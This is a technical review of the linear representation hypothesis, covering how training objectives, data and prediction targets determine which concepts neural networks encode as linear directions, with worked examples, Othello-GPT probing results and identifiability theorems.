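# How the training objective shapes which concepts a neural network represents linearly

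## What it means for a concept to be linearly represented, and the main kinds of training

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a neural network encodes a concept, such as the sex of a person in a text or the harmfulness of a request, as a direction in the space of its internal numbers. In the best-known example, which uses word vectors, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman", so roughly the same direction leads from female words to male ones. The hypothesis's name became common only recently. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used it in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis without testing it, because it justifies tools for detecting concepts inside a model or changing how the model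 behaves.

These directions may or may not form during training, without anyone designing them. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures error on some task. The choice of task is the training objective. Language models usually learn to predict the next word, while image models may learn to match two crops of one photograph or to fill in missing patches. Researchers don't yet know how much the objective determines which concepts become directions, and how much depends on the data, the prediction targets and the architecture. This matters in practice because a monitor built on a "harmful request" direction in one model can work in another only if that model has a comparable direction.

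### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position by itself. Neither component replaces the vector; both add their output to it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write the step through layer $l$ as

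$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \sum_{h} \text{Att}_h(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token is called an activation. An activation is a list of 512 numbers in the small model that Nanda and colleagues studied, and several thousand in a large model. After the last layer, a linear map turns the activation into one score per possible token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Image transformers work in much the same way, but use square patches of the image instead of tokens.

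### The main training objectives

GPT-style language models have an autoregressive objective: at every position the network predicts the next token from the tokens before it. For a text of $T$ tokens, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, give the loss as

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

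If the model assigns "mat" a probability of 0.25 after "the cat sat on the", that token adds −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it would add about 0.11.

A masked objective hides a random set $M$ of tokens behind placeholders, and the network recovers them from the visible tokens on both sides:

$$L = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid x_{\text{visible}})$$

If "cat" is hidden in "the cat sat on the mat", the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to "cat". The model can use the words after the gap as well as the word before it to make its prediction.

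The same idea works on images, but the target there is a set of pixel values and the loss is a squared error. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) introduced the standard version, which computes the error on the hidden patches only:

$$L = \sum_{j \in M} \lVert \hat{x}_j - x_j \rVert^2$$

If two hidden pixels have brightness 0.2 and 0.8 and the model predicts 0.3 and 0.6, the squared error is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Uelwer, Robine and colleagues, 2023) explains that the method hides a very large share of the image, for instance 75%, because neighbouring pixels are so alike that a network could otherwise do well by copying nearby visible ones.

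Contrastive objectives have no missing piece to restore. They start from two views of the same item, say two random crops of one photograph, and give the pair similar vectors while pushing the vectors of other items away. The usual loss, InfoNCE, comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which treats the task as picking the one true match out of a set of candidates. The version in *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) compares vectors by their cosine. Let $c_0$ be the cosine between the first view and its match, and $c_1$ to $c_K$ the cosines between the first view and $K$ non-matching items (the negatives). A temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates near misses from clear ones:

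$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{c_0/\tau}}{e^{c_0/\tau} + e^{c_1/\tau} + \dots + e^{c_K/\tau}}$$

If an example has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its match and of 0.2 and 0 with two negatives, then at a temperature of 0.5 the match gets about 67% of the softmax total and the loss is 0.41.

Self-distillation also uses two views of each image, but no negatives. A student network receives one view and learns to reproduce a teacher network's output on the other. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. In DINO, a widely used method, the student might be given a small crop of a dog's ear and have to match the teacher's output for a crop that shows most of the dog. The student could match the teacher perfectly if both gave the same output for every image, a failure called collapse. DINO prevents this by updating only the student with gradient descent, and by centring and sharpening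 the teacher's outputs so that they neither spread out evenly nor settle on a single value.

InfoNCE is a function of the angles between the network's output vectors, so it constrains their geometry directly. The token losses constrain probabilities and the pixel loss constrains brightness values, so these losses shape the activations only through the layers that convert them into probabilities or pixels.

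### Four claims behind one phrase

"Linearly represented" has no single agreed meaning. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) identifies at least three in use: a linear classifier can measure the concept, the differences between paired examples share one direction, or adding a vector changes the concept in the output. Lee and colleagues also distinguish information that is present in an activation from information that the rest of the network uses.

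This classifier is called a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights on labeled examples, then test the probe on new ones. High accuracy means that a weighted sum is enough to extract the information, but the probe may not have isolated the concept. Park and colleagues point out that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe could learn that correlation too. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, also worry about spurious correlations and add that probes do not show how a model organizes its information as a whole.

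Parallelism is a stricter requirement, which is that a concept has the same direction in every context. A concept's direction is the vector along which activations move when the concept changes and everything else stays fixed. Researchers estimate it by subtracting the mean activation of one group from that of another. For example, they can compute a male-female direction in English and another in French, then take the cosine between the two. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) averages this cosine over all pairs of contexts, so a value of 1 means that all contexts share one direction. A related test fits a probe in some contexts and measures its accuracy in others. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) reports plain probe accuracy, transfer across contexts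 and parallelism separately.

Researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations while it runs. A vector used this way is called a steering vector. When researchers have no labelled examples, they often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction, together with the inputs that activate it, is called a feature, and people work out afterwards what concept it tracks. Lee and colleagues cite a well-known case in which amplifying one feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet led the model to write about the Golden Gate Bridge.

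Successful steering does not show that the model normally uses the direction. A large shift along a direction can change the output even if activations barely vary along it on normal inputs. A more convincing experiment flips the concept's value in an otherwise normal run and checks whether the output changes exactly as the new value implies.

### A probe that works without parallelism

A representation can have high readability but low parallelism, as a small example shows. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, analyse items with two concepts, shape and colour. Shape is +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and colour is +1 for red and −1 for blue. A toy network's activation could then consist of three numbers: the shape, the colour, and their product.

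| Item | Activation |
|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1, 1) |
| Red circle | (−1, 1, −1) |
| Blue square | (1, −1, −1) |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1, 1) |

A probe that uses only the first number separates squares from circles perfectly. But the shape direction, square minus circle, is (1, 1, 1) − (−1, 1, −1) = (2, 0, 2) among red items and (1, −1, −1) − (−1, −1, 1) = (2, 0, −2) among blue items. The cosine between these directions is (4 − 4)/8 = 0. A probe fitted only on red items would have the direction (1, 0, 1), which gives the blue square and the blue circle the same score.

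Multiplying the third number by a factor $k$ scales the interaction between shape and colour. Yang and colleagues show that parallelism then equals $(1-\nu)/(1+\nu)$, where $\nu$ is the strength of the interaction relative to shape, here $k^2$. They also derive an approximate error rate for a probe trained on red items and tested on blue ones. With random noise of standard deviation 0.5 on each number, their formula gives the following.

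| $k$ | Parallelism | Error using the first number, all items | Error of a red-trained probe on blue items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.3% | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 2 | −0.6 | 2.3% | 99.6% |

The third column is the same in every row, so a researcher who tested the probe only on a mixture like the one it was fitted on would miss the failures in the fourth column.

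Trained networks show the same gap. Alleman and colleagues trained small networks to sort four random clusters of inputs into two classes, varying only the function that each hidden unit applies to its input, either tanh or ReLU. Probes recovered the class well in both cases, but the tanh networks developed high parallelism, while the ReLU networks kept more of the original arrangement of the inputs. Yang and colleagues trained a deeper network on pictures of coloured shapes, and its parallelism rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1.

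### The strong and the weak hypothesis

The strong form of the hypothesis holds that networks encode every concept they use as a linear direction, while the weak form holds that they encode some concepts this way. Lee and colleagues cite counterexamples to the strong form, including the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. Counterexamples can't refute the weak form, because it doesn't claim that any particular concept is encoded linearly.

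They propose replacing the general question with specific claims. They argue that a claim becomes testable once it names a model, a layer, a concept (which they call a "feature") and a dataset, and requires some weighted sum of the activation to predict the concept with an average error below a set tolerance. Whether the model uses the concept is a separate claim, which needs an intervention to test. The result can depend on each of these choices. One set of word vectors, GloVe, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one. In a 28-layer language model, probes and steering vectors for refusal, truthfulness and several other concepts worked best at layer 15. Studies also define concepts differently. "Gender" meant the step from "king" to "queen" in one study and bias in sentences about nurses in another.

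A clear example comes from the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs and capture their opponent's discs by enclosing them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer autoregressive transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the sequence of squares played, not the rules or the board, but its top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the time. The researchers then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate above 20% at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% they reached on an untrained network, while non-linear probes had an error rate as low as 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

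Nanda and colleagues probed the same network but labelled the discs "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, instead of black and white. In their tests, linear probes for colour were 62% to 75% accurate, while accuracy for ownership started at 90.9% and passed 99% in the later layers. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly identical numbers. Ownership is easier to read linearly because the model predicts the moves of both players, as Nanda notes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, and the legality of a move depends only on which discs belong to the mover and which to the opponent.

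The toy vectors above show why colour looked non-linear. A black disc is "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even ones, so colour is the product of ownership and turn. If the activations encode ownership but not this product, the direction from white to black reverses between odd and even moves. Parallelism is then −1, and no single probe can separate the colours over a whole game. A single probe can still distinguish empty squares from occupied ones, which probably accounts for much of what the colour probes got right.

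There is also unusually good evidence that the Othello model uses its linear representation of disc ownership. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the model's activations to flip the represented ownership of a disc in 1,000 test positions, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that compact rules, stated mostly in terms of ownership, described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one late layer well. Switching off the neurons for one pattern of discs reduced the probability of moves made legal by that pattern nearly twice as much as the probability of moves made legal by another pattern.

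Towards the end of a game, the model often finds the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes can recover the full board. Edits that flip a disc still work at that stage, with 0.11 errors on average. Nanda and colleagues suspect that several mechanisms run in parallel, so a successful edit does not show that the model relies only on the board.

### Why training objectives are hard to compare

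A change as small as relabelling the discs can reverse the verdict on one network, so comparing two networks with different objectives needs great care. Ready-made models rarely differ in the objective alone. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues point out that the autoregressive text models that had beaten masked ones on standard benchmarks were also much larger and had trained on far more text. Their study holds architecture, size and data constant across the two objectives, but the attention pattern and the number of predictions still differ. Each token in their autoregressive models can draw only on earlier tokens, while in their masked models it can draw on both sides. A text of 2,048 tokens yields 2,048 prediction terms under the autoregressive loss, but about 819 when the masked loss hides 40% of the tokens.

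In principle, a transformer's attention pattern can be chosen independently of its training objective. *ENTP* (2024) trains transformers to predict the next token while letting all the tokens so far attend to one another, which means reprocessing the whole text each time a token is added. Few comparisons of concept directions include such a control.

For image models, the main complication is augmentation, the random changes, often including mirroring, that produce the two views. Training a model to give a photograph and its mirror image the same representation favours activations that don't distinguish left from right, so a missing "faces left" direction would be due to the augmentation as much as to the contrastive loss. The effect of the objective also depends on the data. *Position* (2026) argues that contrastive learning relies on the assumption that different images show different things,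 and it reports that DINO models got worse when generic photographs without a central object were added to their training set. A comparison on one collection of images may therefore not hold on another.

The final layer that researchers measure is closer to the loss in some models than in others. Many contrastive and self-distilled models are trained with extra layers on top, which researchers later discard. Researchers also discard the part of a masked autoencoder that reconstructs the pixels, but they keep a language model's last layer. Separately, if a model's activations all point in roughly similar directions, a tendency known as anisotropy, the cosines between them will be high whatever concepts they encode.

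## How prediction losses produce linear directions

A language model's loss depends only on the probabilities it assigns to tokens. But the last step in computing those probabilities involves a dot product, and most theories of linear representation start from that step.

### One form for three losses

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that many training objectives share one formula. Let $x$ be the input, $y$ a possible output and $S$ the set of candidate outputs. The network computes a vector $f(x)$ for the input and a vector $g(y)$ for each candidate, and gives $y$ the probability

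$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y' \in S} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

Training then increases the probability of the correct output. The objectives differ in what $x$, $y$ and $S$ stand for:

| Objective | Input $x$ | Output $y$ | Candidates $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | The tokens so far | The next token | The whole vocabulary |
| Masked (text) | The text with gaps | A hidden token | The whole vocabulary |
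| Contrastive (InfoNCE) | One view of an item | The matching view | The match and the negatives |

In a language model, $f(x)$ is the last-layer activation and $g(y)$ is the output vector of token $y$, which is a row of the final linear map. Under InfoNCE, a network computes $g(y)$ too, and the candidates vary between examples. InfoNCE with cosine similarity also belongs to this family, because it scales both vectors to length one and dividing by the temperature only rescales $f$. Ordinary image classification has the same form, with one output vector per class. Word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors, falls just outside the family because it applies an extra non-linear function to the score.

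Pixel reconstruction predicts pixel values instead of choosing among candidates. Minimizing its squared error is equivalent to maximizing the probability of the true pixels, if we assume they are normally distributed around the prediction $\hat{y}$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The log ratio of the probabilities of two images $y_1$ and $y_0$ is then $\hat{y}\cdot(y_1 - y_0)/\sigma^2$ plus a term that does not depend on the input. The vector $\hat{y}$ in this dot product is the predicted image, but the activations that researchers study come from the encoder. Several non-linear decoder layers separate those activations from the prediction, so the loss does not force the encoder to represent any concept linearly.

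### From log-odds to directions

The sum in the denominator is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another. The logarithm of the ratio, called the log-odds, is

$$\log \frac{p(y_1 \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(y_1) - g(y_0)\big)$$

Suppose a toy model uses vectors of two numbers, with output vectors (1, 1) for "king", (−1, 1) for "queen", (1, −1) for "roi" and (−1, −1) for "reine". If the activation is $(a, b)$, the log-odds of "king" against "queen" are $2a$, and so are those of "roi" against "reine". A sentence with "he" might favour "king" by nine to one, and changing "he" to "she" might make it favour "queen" by nine to one. Then $a$ is 1.10 with "he" and −1.10 with "she", so swapping the pronoun moves the activation by 2.20 along the first axis. If the swap has the same effect on the odds in French sentences, it moves the activation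 by the same amount along that axis.

More generally, if changing a concept shifts the log-odds between any two given outputs by an amount that does not depend on the rest of the context, then the resulting change in $f$ has a fixed dot product with each difference between output vectors. If those differences span the whole space, only one vector has all these dot products, so the concept has a single direction and its parallelism is 1.

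A concept is not guaranteed to have a linear direction if its effect on the output depends on context. For example, if the odds between two outputs depend on whether an item is red and square or blue and round, the activation must also encode the product of shape and colour, which lowers parallelism, as in the earlier example. Linear representation therefore depends as much on the structure of the prediction targets as on the softmax, and Yang and colleagues derive a law that relates the two.

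Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) prove in *All or None* that the difference between the output vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest", within the part of the space that affects the predictions, exactly when the log-odds of one pair are the same constant multiple of the other's in every context. The proof doesn't depend on what the words mean, and Marconato and colleagues point out that pairs of random strings could have parallel differences too. They suggest that the parallels people notice reflect regularities in human text.

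### The same predictions give the same activations, up to a linear map

Two models can have very different weights and still make identical predictions. Roeder and colleagues asked what the activations of such models must have in common. Their theorem requires a diversity condition. If each activation contains $M$ numbers, there must be $M$ pairs of outputs whose differences $g(y_A) - g(y_B)$ are linearly independent in both models, which takes at least $M+1$ outputs. The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 numbers per activation and about 50,000 tokens, far more than the minimum of 769. A classifier with ten classes and 64 numbers per activation can't meet the condition.

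The proof is short. Put the $M$ differences side by side as the columns of a matrix, $L_1$ for the first model and $L_2$ for the second. Equal probabilities mean equal log-odds for every pair, so

$$L_1^\top f_1(x) = L_2^\top f_2(x)$$

The diversity condition makes both matrices invertible, which gives

$$f_1(x) = A\, f_2(x), \qquad A = (L_1^\top)^{-1} L_2^\top$$

The matrix $A$ depends only on the output vectors, so one linear map converts the second model's activations into the first's for every input. Any property that a linear probe can read in one model is also readable by a linear probe in the other, and the map keeps parallel directions parallel.

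Angles between directions that are not parallel can change without affecting the predictions. Wang (2026) explains in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* that multiplying all activations by an invertible matrix, and all output vectors by its inverse transpose, leaves every score unchanged. In the representation of shape, colour and their product, halving the third number in each activation and doubling the third number in each output vector would preserve the predictions but raise the parallelism of shape from 0 to 0.6. So the loss can force a parallelism of exactly 1, but it does not determine the intermediate values that researchers usually measure.

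The cosine version of InfoNCE leaves less freedom because its vectors all have length one. If the vectors point in enough different directions, a linear map that keeps them at length one must be a rotation or reflection, which also preserves the angles between them. However, this applies to the vectors used in the loss, and researchers often discard the layers that produce them.

The theorem describes perfectly matched models, which real training never produces. To see how closely finite training approaches this ideal, Roeder and colleagues trained pairs of contrastive networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Each network had to match a patch from the top half of an image to a patch from the bottom half. They then found the linear maps that best aligned the two networks' vectors. The alignment improved with more training, more data and wider networks.

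### Which linear properties carry over

Marconato and colleagues removed the diversity condition and the requirement that both models have activations of the same size. Without diversity, some parts of an activation may have no effect on any output. Suppose the activations in the toy model with "king" and "queen" had a third number, and every output vector had a zero in that position. The third number could then take any value without changing the predictions. The "she" to "he" step might be (2.2, 0, 5) in one context and (2.2, 0, −5) in another, and the cosine between these two steps is −0.68. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models have the same output distribution if and only if an invertible linear map connects the parts of their activations that affect the output.

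They then ask which linear properties all models with the same predictions must share. Their main example is a text followed by a question about it, such as "All roads lead to Rome" followed by "Is the text written in English?" A model represents the question linearly if a fixed linear map plus a constant takes the activation for the text alone to the activation for the text with the question, at least in the part relevant to the answer. A linear probe on the activation for the text alone can then recover the model's answer. Models with the same next-token distribution either all represent the question linearly or all fail to, provided the linear relationship involves only the part of the activation that affects outputs.

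The concept in this theorem is the model's own answer to a question, which may differ from a human label. The theorem also guarantees parallelism only within the part of the activations that affects outputs. Yet researchers often see parallel directions in two-dimensional plots of full activations. Large variation that doesn't affect outputs would hide these directions, so Marconato and colleagues infer that such variation is small in practice. They suggest this could be because the chosen activation size happens to satisfy the diversity condition, or because the training algorithm or architecture favours some of the equivalent models over others.

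### Why directions form in the first place

An all-or-none theorem doesn't determine which of the two cases holds. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) addresses this question with a simplified model of language. The model has a set of hidden yes-or-no concepts, and each token corresponds to one complete setting of them. "King" and "queen", for example, differ only in gender. A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open, as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. Predicting the next token then amounts to predicting the open concepts from the fixed ones.

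The first route to linearity is the log-odds argument. If the odds of male against female are the same in every context that leaves gender open, then "king" and "queen" have the same log-odds as "man" and "woman" in those contexts. The vector from "queen" to "king" is then parallel to the vector from "woman" to "man", at least within the span of those contexts' vectors. The odds are constant when the concepts are statistically independent, but real text rarely meets this condition because the odds of a male word depend heavily on the topic.

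The second route depends on how gradient descent behaves when the right answer is certain. Once a context fixes the gender as male, female words should have a probability of zero. A softmax can only approach zero, by making the scores ever more different. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the output vectors of a male word and its female counterpart, and let $w_1$ and $w_0$ be the activations for contexts that fix the gender as male and as female. Jiang and colleagues study the loss

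$$L = e^{-\Delta\cdot w_1} + e^{\Delta\cdot w_0}$$

Gradient descent changes $\Delta$ by a multiple of

$$w_1 e^{-\Delta\cdot w_1} - w_0 e^{\Delta\cdot w_0}$$

The difference between the two words in each pair therefore moves along combinations of the same two vectors. These differences keep growing, so their random starting values matter less, and they all converge on the direction that separates $w_1$ from $w_0$ by the widest margin. Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine between any two of them tends to 1. If the activations are also trained, and start out orthogonal and equal in length, the step from $w_0$ to $w_1$ ends up in the same direction as $\Delta$.

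These proofs cover only one piece of the training problem, with two contexts and a simplified loss, but simulations suggest the effect is broader. Jiang and colleagues generated random systems of three to seven concepts, most of them dependent on one another, and trained small models on every combination of known and unknown concepts. The average cosine between a concept's directions was at least 0.97 for both output vectors and activations. The models learned by filling in randomly hidden concepts, so the experiment resembles masked prediction at least as much as next-token prediction.

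Jiang and colleagues also tested Meta's language model LLaMA-2, using word pairs that Park and colleagues had collected for 27 concepts, such as translation between two languages or changing a verb to its past tense. Output-vector differences for the same concept pointed in partly similar directions, while those for different concepts were almost orthogonal. To compare activations with output vectors, Jiang and colleagues took passages from books in two languages and averaged the change in activation from one language to the other. The French–Spanish direction was closest to the output-vector directions for related language concepts. The cosine similarities were all lower than in the simulations, which Jiang and colleagues attribute partly to the complexity of language and partly to concepts that may need more than one dimension. The results fit the theory, but they don't show that gradient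 descent was the cause, because there was no comparison model trained in another way.

A one-to-one match between tokens and concept settings is unrealistic, since one word can express several combinations of concepts and some concepts, such as a speaker's intent, may leave little trace in the text. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop this assumption and allow concepts with more than two values. They show that

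$$f(x) \approx A\,\ell(x) + b$$

where $\ell(x)$ lists the log probability of every possible combination of concepts given the text, and $A$ and $b$ are constant. If two texts differ in a single yes-or-no concept, and each text makes the value nearly certain, their activations differ along one direction. For example, if the probability of "French" rises from 1% to 99%, its log probability rises by 4.6 and that of "not French" falls by 4.6, and $A$ turns this change into a vector. Adding that vector to another activation has the same effect as changing the probability of the concept, which would explain why steering vectors work. A linear probe reverses the map.

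The approximation holds when the text and the next token together almost determine the concepts, and when no single token shifts their probabilities much. The second condition is hard to meet, because a token such as "queen" carries plenty of information about gender on its own. Liu and colleagues defend it by arguing that most tokens depend on only a small share of all concepts.

To test this on real models, they computed a difference direction and trained a linear probe for each of the same 27 concepts, then took the dot product of every direction with every probe. In the Pythia, LLaMA and DeepSeek-R1 models, the results formed a near-identity matrix, with values near 1 for matching concepts and much lower ones elsewhere. This is weak evidence for the theory, because the directions and probes came from the same word pairs and so were likely to agree, and unrelated vectors with thousands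 of entries are usually close to orthogonal anyway. Liu and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders, with less favourable results. They looked for the feature that best tracked each concept's estimated probability, and the average correlation stayed below 0.8 for all four types of autoencoder they trained.

### Does the architecture force linearity?

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) attribute linear directions to the transformer's design. An attention head multiplies activations by a fixed matrix when it moves information from one position to another, and the output layer also multiplies them by a fixed matrix to produce token scores. Saurez and colleagues prove that any feature read through such a linear step must occupy the same subspace in every context. They argue that this subspace is a single direction for a yes-or-no feature.

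The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because Saurez and colleagues' definition of a readable feature already requires that a weighted sum of the token scores recovers its value. Any such sum is also a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so the direction exists by definition. It remains an open question whether a network makes harmfulness or truth readable in this way. Transformers also have non-linear components that could use information in other forms. These include the MLP layers and, as Saurez and colleagues acknowledge, the part of attention that determines which positions to read from.

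One of their experiments is more informative than the theorem. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced the linear output layer with a small MLP. They also trained a linear probe on the MLP's input activations, without letting the probe influence the network. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy and the probe only about 20%. With some random seeds, however, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, a structure known from earlier work on modular arithmetic, and the probe succeeded too. So the prediction loss allowed the answer to be linearly readable at that layer but didn't require it.

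This result is compatible with the softmax theorems. When the output layer is an MLP, the theorems apply to the activation just before the MLP's last linear map, which is the vector $f(x)$ in the shared formula. The probe failed on an earlier layer, which the theorems do not cover. The layers that researchers keep from many contrastive image models are also earlier than the one the theorems cover.

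Saurez and colleagues also predict that a word's activation gives the direction for its concept, so the activation for "France" should point the same way as the activation for "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In LLaMA3-8B, they used the activations of class names as directions to sort descriptions into classes. The best attention head for each task reached 84% accuracy on six kinds of animals, 83% on five countries and 52% on six emotions. Selecting the best head each time inflates these figures somewhat.

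GPT-2 Small counts against the architectural account. It has the same linear steps as the larger models, but its best attention head classified the six emotions with only 17% accuracy, about the same as guessing. The model's output did contain some relevant information, since choosing the emotion word with the highest probability gave 50% accuracy. A linear output layer evidently does not ensure that a concept's name and its examples share a direction inside the attention heads.

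### One account of autoregressive and masked prediction

The shared softmax form suggests that next-token and masked prediction might organise vectors by a common rule. Wang derives such a rule for output vectors. Two tokens get similar vectors if they occur in similar contexts, where "context" means whatever the objective lets the model see when it predicts the token. Wang measures the difference between two tokens' contexts with the Hellinger distance $H$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If predictions are perfect and $d$ is the distance between the two output vectors, then

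$$1 - e^{-b^2 d^2/8} \;\le\; H^2 \;\le\; 1 - e^{-B^2 d^2/8}$$

where $b$ and $B$ are constants that depend on how much the activations vary in different directions. In a simulation with 16 groups of tokens and a next-token objective, the distances between groups of output vectors had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences between their contexts.

Imperfect predictions loosen the bounds on $H$ by $\sqrt{\epsilon/p}$, where $\epsilon$ is the average prediction error and $p$ is the frequency of the rarer token. Since $H$ is never more than 1, the bounds are informative only if the error is smaller than the frequency. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the average token has a frequency of 0.00002, and a real language model is unlikely to have an error that small. For most tokens, the result therefore describes a tendency but doesn't guarantee it in practice.

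The rule can also give different results for the two objectives because their contexts differ. The words "a" and "an" follow much the same text, but the sounds that come after them differ almost completely. A masked model should place their output vectors far apart because its input includes the next word, while an autoregressive model, which uses only the preceding text, should separate them less.

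Wang extends the analysis to linear probes on activations and splits a probe's excess error into two parts. One comes from having few labelled examples, and the other depends on how well pretraining has arranged the contexts for the task. Even when prediction error is low, the second part is small only for concepts whose evidence is close to a weighted sum of the activation's entries.

### Where the theory stops

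Most of these results concern the last layer. Lee and colleagues note that one formulation of the hypothesis is defined only for the activation just before the output map. But probes and steering vectors often work best near the middle of a network, where many non-linear steps may follow. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 and found that the last layers were more linearly related across the models than the earlier layers, as their theorem suggests.

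The concept also has to affect the output. When a chat model is about to answer a request, the request's harmfulness changes the odds of "Sorry" against "Sure", so the log-odds formula gives a reason to expect a harmfulness direction in the last layer. Halfway through the request, harmfulness may barely change the odds of the next word, and the formula then gives no reason to expect a direction.

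The identifiability proof also assumes that two models make equal predictions, which is an idealisation, and nearly equal predictions do not guarantee similar representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen and Marconato, 2025) proves that two models can have dissimilar representations even when their output distributions are arbitrarily close by the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This measure weights each output by its probability, so disagreements about unlikely outputs barely change it. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, their log-odds for that token differ by about 6.9, but the divergence grows by only a few millionths. The linear map in the proof depends on log-odds, so such differences can have a large effect on it. Nielsen and Marconato observed the same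 problem in models trained on CIFAR-10. They also define a stricter distance under which close predictions do imply similar representations, and in their synthetic experiments wider networks were closer to each other by this distance.

Models trained on different objectives don't satisfy the premise of equal output distributions, even approximately. For example, an autoregressive model and a masked model predict from different inputs, so their output distributions differ even if both predict perfectly. Marconato and colleagues also assume a shared vocabulary, which excludes many pairs of language models trained on the same objective.

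A change in the input can shift the ideal log-odds by the same amount under contrastive and predictive training. This happens when both losses train on the same pairs of inputs and outputs, and InfoNCE, the contrastive loss, draws its negatives at random from the same collection as the matches. The best possible InfoNCE score for a candidate is then $\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y)$, plus a constant for each input, whereas the best score under next-token prediction is $\log p(y \mid x)$ plus such a constant. The extra term, $\log p(y)$, depends on how common the output is and does not change with the input, so it does not affect the shift. In practice the pairs are very different: a contrastive image loss rewards encoding whatever two crops of a photograph have in common, while a language model's loss rewards encoding whatever helps to predict the next word.

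## How training data and prediction targets decide which concepts become linear

A network learns to encode whatever helps it predict its targets, so the same inputs can produce different directions when the targets change. Yang and colleagues calculated the size of this effect in a linear network with one hidden layer, which is simple enough to solve exactly. The network learns by reducing the squared error between its output and a target vector.

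### A solvable network with two concepts

The inputs again vary in shape, $s$, and colour, $c$, each coded as +1 or −1. Apart from random noise, any input vector that depends on these two concepts has the form

$$x = x_0 + s\,x_S + c\,x_C + sc\,x_{SC}$$

The signal $x_S$ changes with shape in the same way for both colours. The interaction $x_{SC}$ makes the effect of shape depend on colour. The ratio of their squared lengths, $\nu_x = \lVert x_{SC}\rVert^2 / \lVert x_S\rVert^2$, measures how entangled shape is with colour in the inputs. The targets have the same four parts and a corresponding ratio, $\nu_y$. As in the earlier example, parallelism is 1 when the ratio is 0 and 0 when the ratio is 1.

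During training, the signal and the interaction both grow in the hidden layer. Each grows exponentially at first, at a rate proportional to its strength in the inputs times its strength in the targets. Growth then slows, and each part's strength becomes proportional to the square root of that product. The ratio of interaction to signal therefore approaches $\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}$, and the parallelism of shape approaches

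$$\frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

For example, if $\nu_x$ is 0.64 and $\nu_y$ is 0.25, the square root of their product is 0.4 and the final parallelism is 0.6/1.4, or 0.43, which is between that of the raw inputs (0.22) and that of the targets (0.6). In the table, the inputs are fixed and only the targets vary.

| $\nu_x$ | $\nu_y$ | $\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}$ | Final parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
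| 0.64 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.43 |
| 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
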